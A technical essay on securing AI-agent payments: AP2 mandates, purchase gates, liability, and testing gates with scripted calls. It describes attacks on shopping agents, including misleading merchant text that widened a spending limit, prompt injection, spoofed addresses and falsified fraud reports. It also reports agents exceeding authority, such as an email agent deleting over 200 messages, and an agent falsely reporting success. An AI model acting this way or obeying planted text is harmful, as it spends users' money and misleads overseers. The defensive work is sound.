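1. **Open mandates.** The agent drafts two records of the user's limits. The open checkout mandate lists the K-220, a quantity of 1 and seller S-7. The open payment mandate sets a maximum of $90 and names S-7 as the payee. It also contains a hash, or digest, of the open checkout mandate.
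2. **Approval.** A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows both mandates to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
3. **Checkout.** The agent fills a cart. S-7 returns a signed checkout for one K-220 at $85 in all.
4. **Closed mandates.** The agent's software signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order. Both contain the hash of S-7's checkout.
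5. **Payment check.** The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. The amount is within the limit and S-7 is an allowed payee, so it issues a payment token.
6. **Item check.** S-7 compares the order with the open checkout mandate. Its payment processor then verifies that the token belongs to this checkout and charges $85.

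If the user is present at the checkout, the user approves the finished cart directly and the open mandates are unnecessary.

The shared hash prevents anyone from using the payment approval for a different cart, even one that holds another keyboard at the same price.

No single company has to check every field. AP2's standard limits for the checkout mandate cover sellers and items but not the price. To protect privacy, the credential provider receives a hash of the checkout instead of its contents, so it can check the price but not the item. The seller therefore has to check the item, even though it profits from the sale. A seller that skipped this check could take payment for the wrong keyboard, although the signed records would expose this in a dispute.

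The shop also has to support AP2. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the shop must sign the price and line items and the agent's platform must supply the mandates, but only once both have agreed to use the extension.

AP2 is weaker at limiting the number of uses. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present another mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning its language model, responsible for avoiding overlapping mandates, although the same document treats every model as a potential attacker. "Non-deterministic" may be a drafting error for "deterministic". Either way, a developer who wants a grant to work only once should enforce that in the gate.

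For repeat purchases, the user can set a budget and a schedule, and the companies that check the mandate must keep track of earlier payments. Developers need to be careful with the units. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. A complete sample mandate correctly uses 20000 for $200. The budget's definition doesn't specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one company reads the budget in dollars and another reads it in cents, their limits will differ by a factor of 100.

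### A missing restriction counts as permission

In August 2026 Aviv and colleagues published the security analysis of AP2 that includes the attack on a camera purchase. The merchant's quote of $50 to $80 went above the user's $50 limit and did not include a payee. The agent's software created a restriction for each value in the quote, so the resulting mandate restricted the amount but allowed payment to anyone.

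The second agent would have caught both problems under its original instructions, but an update to its prompt allowed it to accept differences that seemed justified by the circumstances. The merchant provided a justification by claiming in its terms that the purchase might need extra authorization and that the payee would be settled at checkout.

The approval screen showed the $80 maximum and the unrestricted payee but described both as headroom for the checkout. The user approved, and every signature was valid.

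The missing payee caused no error because restrictions are optional under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, and a company checking a mandate evaluates only the ones it finds. If it finds a restriction it does not recognize, it must refuse. A payment will therefore fail if a developer misspells the name of the payee restriction, but succeed if the developer leaves the restriction out.

The same applies to a Stripe token without a seller and an AWS session without a budget. There are good reasons to make these fields optional. For example, someone who wants concert tickets may not care who sells them. But an empty field does not show whether the user accepted any seller or the software lost the user's choice. A format that required either a list of sellers or an explicit "any seller" would distinguish the two.

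Aviv and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard at the approval step. The trusted surface should state clearly when a mandate has no payee restriction, and refuse to sign it unless the user explicitly authorized leaving the payee open. They also recommend moving the rule for alerting the user from the prompt into ordinary code with a version history.

Three other attacks in the analysis resemble the gate defects in earlier sections:

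- **Loose matching.** An attacker advertised an address for the AP2 extension with the digit "1" in place of the letter "l". The agent accepted the near match and fell back to AP2's first version, which has weaker protection against reused mandates.
- **An incomplete identifier.** A credential provider served many shops but did not record which shop each approval belonged to. One shop could submit a reference from a rival's order and receive the payment token of the rival's customer.
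- **A value supplied by the agent.** A thief with a stolen card number ran a shopping agent that reported a low risk of fraud and a completed identity check. The payment companies trusted the report and skipped the check.

The researchers cataloged 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete AP2 deployment was publicly available, so they demonstrated the attacks on a test system they built. The results show that the attacks can work, but not how common they would be in real shops.

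They also built a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in an AP2 system's code and behavior. It found all six threats tested in one design but only three of five in a design where several agents share the work. One of the two it missed was misleading text that influences a mandate before the user signs it, which is how the merchant got the camera limit raised.

### Europe's rule on amount and payee

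European law also ties a payer's approval to a particular payment. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 calls this dynamic linking. It applies to remote payments that require strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone.

The provider must show the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one must invalidate the code. If a user approved a payment of €85 to seller S-7, the code would not work for €105 or for another seller.

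The rule does not cover the item, so the same code would work if S-7 charged €85 for a different keyboard. AP2's hash is stricter because it covers the whole signed checkout, including the items.

An agent that buys something later may not have an exact price when the user approves. In a similar situation with payment cards, where the final amount is unknown and the payer agrees to have a certain sum blocked, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to that sum. An approval to block €90 would work much like the cap in the keyboard grant.

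### Limiting the loss and checking the task

The main argument for these controls is that they limit losses even when the agent fails. AP2 uses signed limits to contain the damage from prompt injection, which its designers assume nobody can reliably prevent. A $90 card limits the loss to $90, whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a model error or a bug in the gate.

Mandates can also stop a purchase the user never wanted. In Luitel's shirt example, a shop that required an AP2 mandate would have had grounds to refuse, because the user had not signed one.

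Most payment controls have no information about the agent's task, which is the argument against relying on them. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a vacation. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment is authorized, and each seller delivers what the agent ordered.

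A grant could prevent some of these mistakes by recording the dates and requiring refundable tickets, and Wagman proposes mandates with conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". But it would be hard to list everything that makes a hotel suitable for a family. The objection is therefore stronger for a vacation than for the K-220, where the user has already chosen the item and AP2 can record its number. It applies fully to Stripe's tokens, card limits and AWS sessions, which have no item field even when the user has named an exact product.

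Stripe's own design for a refrigerator that orders groceries checks the items against a separate household policy rather than relying on the payment credential. Ordinary code compares the merchant, items, quantities, total and delivery details of each checkout with the policy to determine whether the agent may request payment. The agent receives limited authority to pay only after the checkout passes. Stripe suggests that a language model could help the household write the rules but should not decide whether a payment follows them.

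Another option is to have the user approve every purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, still requires this. Wagman expects the requirement to disappear because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". One extra tap still seems a minor inconvenience when buying a single keyboard, but it becomes a burden with agents that make dozens of purchases a day. Those agents most need an authorization check that works without the user.

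For now, a payment limit on the card or token is best used as a backstop to limit the loss if the gate fails. The gate should check the item and the total against the grant. The limit is more useful if the software sets it from the amount in the grant, because a limit copied from a bad order will allow that order.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In the United States, the answer depends partly on how the agent paid. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide from a law firm, explains the main rules:

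| Payment | When the law treats it as authorized | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if it exceeded its instructions | The bank usually does not have to refund it |
| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The user can still dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
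| Wire transfer or business payment order | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The payment generally binds the customer, even if unauthorized |

If an agent bought the $70 keyboard instead of the K-220, the user would probably have a better chance of getting the money back after paying by credit card than by bank transfer. When a card dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss. Large shops may be able to pass it on to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

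The law is less clear about disputes between the user and the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide these case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records exist. Its example is a flight that meets the user's stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was an unstated condition.

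Card networks are adding their own requirements. Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Following these rules probably protects a company from network fines, but users can still bring claims against it.

Wagman argues that the industry should decide in advance who pays, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. To encourage the use of chip cards, card companies similarly made the party that had not adopted the technology bear certain fraud losses. Under such a rule, the developer of a gate that doesn't check item numbers would be a strong candidate to pay for the wrong keyboard.

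AP2's signed records help an investigator establish what happened in a dispute. The shared hash links the checkout mandate to the payment mandate, and the receipts show which companies accepted them. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how an investigator can obtain them. Luitel points out that it also does not decide who bears the loss.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the user's instruction to the shop's order and the final charge.

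Good records can also count against the user. In the camera attack, they would show that the user approved paying any seller up to $80. The original request for a camera at no more than $50 would appear only if the agent's provider had kept it.

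## Building a gate that checks every field

A complete gate compares every field of the grant with a trusted copy of the order, then marks the grant as used before any money moves. To buy the keyboard, the agent calls one tool with the grant's ID and the ID of a checkout at the shop. The software adds the user's identity from the login session.

```
def buy(user, grant_id, checkout_id):
    # No money has moved yet, so every error means a denial
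    try:
        grant = find_live_grant(user, grant_id)    # unused and not expired
        order = sellers[grant.seller].get_checkout(checkout_id)
        if not covers(grant, order):
            return deny("order is outside the grant")
        if not reserve(grant, order):
            return deny("grant was used, expired or changed")
    except Exception as error:
        return deny("gate error", error)

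    # From here on, an error does not prove that the charge failed
    try:
        receipt = pay(order, key=grant.id)         # this order, this total
        mark_used(grant, receipt)
        return "paid"
    except Exception:
        return "outcome unknown"                   # keep the reservation

def covers(grant, order):
    return (
        order.seller == grant.seller
        and order.lines == [(grant.item, grant.quantity)]
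        and order.currency == grant.currency
        and type(order.total_cents) is int
        and type(grant.cap_cents) is int
        and 0 <= order.total_cents <= grant.cap_cents
    )
```

The model chooses which grant to use and which checkout to pay for, but it supplies none of the values that the gate compares. If it picks the checkout for the $480 keyboard, the gate fetches that checkout from S-7, finds the wrong item and denies the call. The gate uses the address for S-7 in its own records, because if the model could supply the address, a fake shop could answer with a checkout for one K-220 at $85.

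The function compares the whole list of items, so a cart that holds a K-220 and a mouse also fails. Nandi and colleagues apply a similar rule in their payment service, which takes the facts of a payment only from the authenticated checkout. The service rejects a request that combines a signed $200 checkout with a separate statement that the price is $1.

The *reserve* step is a single database statement:

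```
UPDATE grants SET state = 'reserved', checkout_hash = :hash
WHERE id = :id AND version = :version
  AND state = 'unused' AND expires_at > now()
```

The version number changes whenever the user edits the grant. If the user lowers the cap to $80 after the gate has read the grant, the version no longer matches and the reservation fails. The hash identifies the exact contents of the order, and *pay* must refuse a checkout whose contents no longer match it.

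If one database held both the grant and the user's balance, as with store credit, the software could use up the grant and take the money in one transaction. A card payment needs the separate reservation.

The function treats errors differently before and after it sends the payment request. If an error occurs before the request, the user has paid nothing, so a denial is accurate. After the request, the outcome may be unknown, and reporting a denial could lead the agent to buy the keyboard again under another grant. If the payment service confirms that it declined the charge, the software can release the reservation.

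### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate is more general. It can check calls to any tool, including refunds and bank account changes, against a policy the operator writes. It runs five stages in order and denies the call at the first failure.

| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | What a shopping operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | List the tools that can spend money |
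| Authorization | Each restricted argument has a permitted value | Restrict the item, seller, quantity and currency |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from zero to the ceiling | Mark the tool as moving money and supply the shop's real total |
| Idempotency | A trusted idempotency key is present | Create the key and make sure that a repeat cannot charge twice |
| Default deny | The call passed every stage without an error | Send every call that can spend money through the gate |

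The fourth stage denies a call that has no key, but the published algorithm does not check whether an earlier purchase used the same key. It also has no stage for expiry. An operator who copied only the five stages would have a gate that checks the item and the amount but lets an agent buy the K-220 twice, or a week after the authorization expired.

A single ScopeGate policy for several purchases could also allow a purchase that mixes terms from different approvals, because each argument has its own list of permitted values and each tool has one ceiling. The operator can avoid this by generating a separate policy for each grant.

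Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation so that planted text cannot change the limits. Taken literally, this rule would also prevent the user from cancelling the keyboard purchase partway through. A shopping gate needs a narrower rule that lets the user, but never the model, change a grant at any time.

In one test, the model GLM-5.2 tried 40 times to get past ScopeGate and saw the reason for each denial. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied all of them. The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't deny legitimate calls is weaker. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but a gate that wrongly denied a quarter of such calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

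### Grants that a model writes

A language model can easily turn the user's sentence into a grant, but both Mellafe Zuvic and Surapani et al. object that an attacker could then manipulate the limits along with the order.

Models also make mistakes without an attacker. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examines models that translate written rules into policy code. The baseline method's policies left out the required condition in 60% of cases where a rule depended on ownership and 44% of cases where it depended on an item's status. The code still compiled, but it granted access to people the rule excluded. Similarly, a shopping grant without its seller field would be valid data but would permit too much.

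Another mistake is to record a broader object than the user named. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a test that deliberately put 120 such errors into a set of rules, for example by writing "patient record" where the original sentence had "patient MID". Writing "keyboard" for "K-220" would be the same error and would turn an exact match into a type match. A second model compared the rules with the sentences and missed 11 of the 120 errors, although several of the 11 may not have been real errors. Such a review is useful before the user sees the grant, but it cannot replace the user's approval.

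Surapani and colleagues suggest both asking the user to approve the limits and using pre-approved templates. The two work well together for a purchase. A template for "one item from one shop, up to a limit" has fixed fields, so a model cannot leave out the seller, and the user has only a few values to check.

The software should also copy values instead of asking the model to repeat them. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a design that pauses to ask the user for details such as a card number, validates the answer with ordinary code and stores it in a variable that later steps read. In a shopping app, the model could find the K-220 in the catalogue and display it, and when the user taps the product, the app could copy its identifier directly into the grant.

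### Grants that a model summarizes

A correct grant can still change if the agent keeps it in memory. Long-running agents periodically summarize their history, and the summary may drop or alter a permission. In February 2026, software condensed an email agent's conversation and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

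*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, a study from September 2026, measured how often this happens. A writer model turned an organization's message history into a memory. An executor model received a request and that memory, but not the history. Ordinary code maintained a hidden ledger that determined whether each request was authorized.

The procurement records authorize categories of purchase rather than individual items, so even a perfect copy of one would not be specific enough to check an order for the K-220. One active record must cover the entire request, including the buyer, vendor, category, amount, currency and time of the order.

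In one procurement case, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the company's purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry can't authorize anything, but the writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor then places a $6,000 order for them.

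The study compared free-text memory with typed memory, which stores each permission as a record with fixed fields. It also compared writing the memory once from the full history with updating it after each batch of messages. The table shows how often the executor carried out unauthorized requests and how often it carried out authorized ones.

| Memory | Unauthorized, procurement | Unauthorized, cybersecurity | Unauthorized, finance | Authorized, average |
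|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 90.2% |
| Typed, written once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 95.9% |
| Typed, updated | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 94.5% |
| Typed, updated, rebuilt from the history every three batches | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 96.0% |

Typed records produced the highest rate of unauthorized actions in all three fields when the writer updated them step by step. In a purchase system, a typed record can be the more dangerous format because a gate can read it and will enforce a wrong limit exactly as written.

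The errors came from the memory, not the executors. When the memory wrongly authorized a request, the executor carried it out in 99% of trials. After the researchers replaced the memory with the correct record, the executor did so in 1 of 390 trials.

The results are averages across seven writer models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.3. All are from 2026 except Qwen-Plus, which is a July 2025 version. The results don't include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the message histories are synthetic. The rates may therefore be too high for the best current agents.

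Filtering the memory caused wrong denials. One filter kept a record only if every source it cited had the power to grant permission. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but authorized ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague's message. Rebuilding the memory from the full history did better but used up to three times as many input tokens as the baseline. The benefit can also fade quickly. In a small procurement test, unauthorized actions reached 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the last rebuild, compared with 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages.

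A purchase gate can avoid the problem by never reading the agent's memory. The grant stays in a database that only the approval screen and the gate can change, and the agent's memory holds only the grant's identifier. If a summary garbles the identifier, the gate finds no grant and denies the order.

### Models that review each call

Some developers give the decision to a second language model, which reads the proposed call together with the user's instructions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers in October 2026 with matched sets of cases. Each set puts one operation, such as a particular refund, in four contexts. Two contexts authorize it and two do not, for example because someone has withdrawn permission. The amount and recipient stay the same, so a reviewer cannot succeed by learning that refunds are risky. A reviewer that always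 approves gets half the cases right but never all four in a set.

The main test had 40 sets, or 160 cases. The researchers asked one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, for its decision in four ways:

| How the software asked for the decision | Sets with all four cases correct | Forbidden operations carried out | Authorized operations carried out | Cases without a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct decision | 22 of 40 | 5 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 0 of 160 |
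| Decision with requirements and evidence | 0 of 40 | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 | 125 of 160 |
| Yes or no, through Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails | 11 of 40 | 43 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 1 of 160 |
| Decision with evidence, in an enforced format | 34 of 40 | 0 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 160 |

The second method stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but mostly because the software could not read the model's malformed output and blocked them by default. The model correctly denied only 22. Forcing the output into a valid format fixed this without adding any information about permissions.

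These scores come from one small model and should not be taken to represent model-based review in general. Two other reviewers, the larger Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from 2025, got all 160 cases right. They were less reliable on 1,215 requests under formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of 767 authorized ones, while the OpenAI model refused 174 of the authorized requests. Adding the OpenAI model as a second reviewer prevented Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval but blocked 171 more authorized requests.

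A model reviewer can also give different answers to the same question. In three runs with random sampling, the direct method let through 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden operations. The reviewer also made some mistakes that a line of code could not make. For example, the small model, answering in the enforced format, blocked a $75 refund when a manager had authorized refunds of up to $100.

Reviewers do better when they know exactly what the user authorized. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), adding a statement of the permitted scope to each request helped models distinguish authorized actions from others. Forty errors remained, of which 26 were missed unauthorized actions and 14 were wrong denials. Ordinary code can often check limits this explicit too. If the user authorizes a keyboard purchase by item number and sets a spending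 cap, code can check every limit.

The best argument for a model reviewer is that some rules depend on the conversation. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared a reviewer that reads the whole dialogue with ToolGuard, a set of code checks that read only the values in a call. The comparison used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts.

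| Agent | No check | Code that reads the call | Model that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (2026) | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code checks blocked legitimate changes, which made two of the three agents worse. Many airline rules require the agent to offer insurance or get the passenger's confirmation, and a call's arguments do not show whether that happened. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a simpler version of their reviewer, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded.

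When the user approves the K-220 on the approval screen, the purchase system can store that approval in the grant as data, so the gate's code can read it without interpreting a conversation. A model reviewer is more useful for requests such as "a quiet keyboard", where the shop has no reliable field for noise. The reviewer can then reject candidates that pass the fixed checks, but it should not be able to approve an order that fails them.

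### ToolFence, a combination of the two

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use models to work out what a task requires and fixed rules to check each call. Before the agent starts, an isolated model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions that the operator has approved. It never reads web pages or other outside content. For each tool the task needs, it writes a permission with a limit on the number of uses and a rule for each argument:

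- The value must equal one that the user or a trusted record supplied.
- The value must come from the output of a particular tool, such as the payee in a bill that the user told the agent to read.
- The agent may choose the value freely because it does not affect authority.

Ordinary code then checks every call. In the paper's shopping example, the user's request authorizes the agent to add one unit of product P17 to the cart, once. If a planted instruction makes the agent propose P99, the check fails because no permission names that product. A second attempt to add P17 also fails because the agent has used up the permission. As with the keyboard gate, the software reserves a use before the call and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unclear.

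When the initial plan leaves out a necessary step, a separate model can review the missing permission and add it. The fixed rules still check the call that follows. This review makes ToolFence more flexible than a fixed list, but it also gives an attacker another model to manipulate.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks through planted text, ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. With ToolFence, the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without protection. A harder test with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, shows what each part contributes.

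| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without checks on values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without added permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |

Removing the checks on values had by far the largest effect on security. Without them, ToolFence still checked which tool the agent called, but almost a quarter of attacks succeeded.

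Another experiment added the checks one at a time. Checking only the tool let through 89% of 285 unauthorized proposals. Requiring values to come from the right source reduced this to 81%, checking the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 2%. All 227 legitimate proposals passed at every level. Each check stopped calls that the others had let through, but the size of each reduction reflects the test's design, because the researchers had added 113 proposals at the wrong stage and 113 repeats.

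The five proposals that still got through came from one task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The rules accepted the account because it came from the right source. ToolFence was also much weaker against long attacks that spread misleading records across many steps. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded. Some made a malicious step look necessary, which could lead the reviewing model to grant too broad a permission.

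### Wrong denials in the airline study

A gate also does harm when it blocks legitimate calls. Reddy and colleagues measured this for their airline gates in July 2026. Without gates, gpt-4o-mini, released in 2024, completed 29.6% of the tasks, and 78% of its observed failures were silent. Four gates raised its success rate to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

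Consistency improved more. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With gpt-5.2, released in December 2025, the overall success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once, so the true gain could be close to zero.

The gates differ widely, which the average does not show. The researchers checked whether each block was correct by comparing the blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They also removed each gate in turn from a set of five.

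| Gate | Blocked calls | Correctly blocked | Change in success after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Has the agent read the record it is changing? | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Is the number of free bags correct? | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Does the change follow the basic economy rules? | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
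| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was right every time, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes to stop 2 bad ones. The average would not have shown this problem, because the set of gates that included the baggage gate still did better than no gates.

An agent can still fail a task when the gate's denials are correct. In one task, the agent kept proposing changes that a gate rejected, and it failed in all five attempts. The gates return a reason with each rejection, which helps the agent find a permitted alternative, and some of the overall improvement may come from those messages. A shopping gate should also report whether the item, the total or the expiry caused the denial, so that the agent can choose cheaper shipping or ask the user for a new grant.

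Gates can also hurt performance where the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with a gate, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

The keyboard gate could also wrongly deny orders. If S-7 adds a free cable to every order, the cart no longer matches the grant exactly and the gate refuses it. The developer could allow extra lines priced at zero, but would first need to account for free trials that later turn into paid subscriptions. Jing and colleagues warn that repeated wrong denials may lead users to switch off the protection or grant broader permissions. A user might, for example, replace a $90 grant for one keyboard with a $500 grant for anything in the shop.

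### When the gate crashes

A gate can crash, for example when the shop's server does not respond or a field contains unexpected data. If it then allows the call, it fails open, which is the opposite of failing closed.

Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to fail open. If one crashes, the software records the error and lets the original call proceed, so a bug in the gate cannot block a legitimate change. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where the bookings are simulated and the aim is to measure how much the rules help. ScopeGate and the keyboard gate fail closed, which means an error in the gate blocks the call.

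The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a call is out of scope when the gate crashes, *L* the loss from allowing such a call, and *D* the cost of denying a legitimate one. Failing closed is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

Suppose a wrong allow costs $486 (the $480 keyboard plus shipping) and a wrong denial wastes $2 worth of the user's time. Failing closed is then better if more than about 0.4% of the calls that coincide with a crash are out of scope. If the user can return the keyboard and loses only $20, the threshold rises to about 9%.

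A malformed order is also more likely to crash the gate than an ordinary one, and a dishonest seller can create one on purpose by putting text where the total should be. If the gate fails open, the seller needs only one unhandled error to get any order through. For purchases, this is a strong reason to fail closed even when most calls are legitimate.

The drawback of failing closed is that an outage at the shop or in the grant database stops every purchase. The software can then offer a direct checkout, where the user reviews the order and pays without the agent. It should also record errors separately from ordinary denials. Otherwise a broken gate can be mistaken for a strict one. The model reviewer, for example, stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but mostly because no program could read its output.

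## Testing a gate with scripted calls

A developer can find most gate defects without running a language model by using deterministic controls. A deterministic control is a scripted tool call whose correct verdict the developer already knows. If the gate returns a different verdict, the fault lies in the gate or the test, because no model took part.

Tests with a model leave gaps, because a gate can only deny calls that the model proposes. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, studied browser agents that approve requests for access to a user's account. In one control, the user's task authorized access to one account, but the web page requested access to a different account for the same application. One model submitted the wrong account in every run, and the gate always rejected it. A gate that compared only the application would have approved these requests. Another model never submitted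 the wrong account, so its runs did not test whether the gate would reject it, whereas a script would have sent the request regardless.

### Running one call

Each test starts from a fresh state, so an earlier purchase cannot affect the result. The script creates an account with a known balance, stores the keyboard grant and adds a checkout to a simulated shop. It then sends the order through the gate to a simulated payment tool and compares the records from before and after.

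```
def run(case, gate):
    world = new_world(available_cents=1_000_000)     # $10,000, no orders
    if case.grant != "none":
        world.add_keyboard_grant()                   # K-220, S-7, at most $90
    if case.grant == "used":
        world.order(gate, "K-220", 8500)             # a first, valid purchase

    money, count = world.available_cents, len(world.orders)
    world.order(gate, case.item, case.total_cents)   # ignore the reply
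    paid = money - world.available_cents
    new_orders = world.orders[count:]

    if world.errors:
        return "no verdict"
    if paid == 0 and new_orders == []:
        return "deny"
    if paid == case.total_cents and new_orders == [case.item]:
        return "allow"
    return "investigate"                             # e.g. money gone, no order
```

The account needs enough money for every order in the test. With a balance of only $500, an $850 order would fail for lack of funds, and the records would look the same as if the gate had denied it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, the analysis of payments from cryptocurrency wallets, describes tests that avoid this problem by using a practically unlimited balance. In separate runs with realistic balances, some payments that were a trillion times too large moved no money because the account could not cover them.

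The script ignores the tool's reply because the reply can be wrong. In two of Hossen's runs, the agent reported in its final answer that it had approved the access, although the server had rejected the request. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a check "self-attested" when the thing under test supplies the answer. They found this flaw in their own software, which recorded the gate responsible for each decision by reading a name that the gate could set.

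The script reads the available balance, which falls as soon as a card hold begins. A hold reserves money before the shop takes it, so a test that reads only completed charges could report a denial while $480 of the user's money is on hold.

If a gate fails closed, a crash looks the same as a correct denial, so the test has to treat crashes separately. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that counts a run only if the reset succeeded and all the expected records are present. Under this rule, a crash counts as neither a pass nor a failure. For this to work in the keyboard test, the gate has to report a missing or used grant as an ordinary denial instead of raising an error.

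To test a used grant, the script makes a real first purchase instead of writing "used" into the database. Otherwise, a gate that checks for the "used" mark but never sets it would pass.

### Changing one field at a time

The first call should be one that the gate must allow, such as buying the K-220 from S-7 at $85. Each unauthorized call should be identical to it except for one invalid field. The keyboard grant has seven fields, so this takes eight calls. Testing every combination of valid and invalid fields would take 2⁷, or 128, calls.

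If a call breaks two rules, a denial doesn't show that both checks work. Software testers call this input masking, where the program stops at the first invalid value and never checks the others. The remedy Fögen and Lichter (2020) describe is to use "strong invalid" inputs, which contain exactly one invalid value or one invalid combination of values.

Signed records can also cause masking. If a tester changes the amount in a signed mandate but keeps the old signature, the signature check rejects the mandate and the amount check never runs, so the tester has to re-sign the changed mandate. For a similar reason, the evaluation of self-generated subgoals does not count a test that only corrupts an outer hash as a test of the rules inside.

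Denying an altered call is evidence that the gate caught the alteration only if the gate allows the original, valid call. *Finbot* (2026) reports a test of software that checks draft answers about payments. The test compared 3,240 clean drafts with copies that each contained one type of error. The software rejected 82.3% of the faulty copies, but it also rejected 570 of the clean drafts. Among pairs whose clean draft passed, it rejected 78.6% of the faulty copies.

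The difference is larger for some errors. When the test added a bare link to each of 224 drafts, the software rejected 38 of them, or 17%. It had already rejected the same 38 without the link, so it never caught the link itself.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of design to 12 ways of authorizing a cryptocurrency payment. The researchers generated 300 sets of user limits for each. Starting from the same saved state, they ran one honest payment and up to nine attacks, each aimed at a different limit. One attack sent the money to someone else, another tried to take slightly more than the approved amount, and a third paid 61 seconds after the authorization expired. The honest payment passed only if the buyer lost exactly the right amount, the seller gained it and the records matched the order.

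With the authorization that x402 clients usually sign, a payment for one order could pass as payment for another order at the same price. In a test, adding a hash of the order's terms to the signed data, with no other change, stopped all 300 of these attacks.

The study includes 31,800 trials, but all 300 repetitions of each test gave the same outcome. You et al. therefore suggest reading the results as 106 checks, each repeated with different inputs. A developer testing a shopping gate will similarly learn more from trying a new kind of call than from sending the same call hundreds of times.

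### Nine calls and three gates

Consider three gates for the keyboard purchase. All of them check the seller, the expiry and whether the agent has already used the grant.

- **Gate T** matches the type of item and checks the cap.
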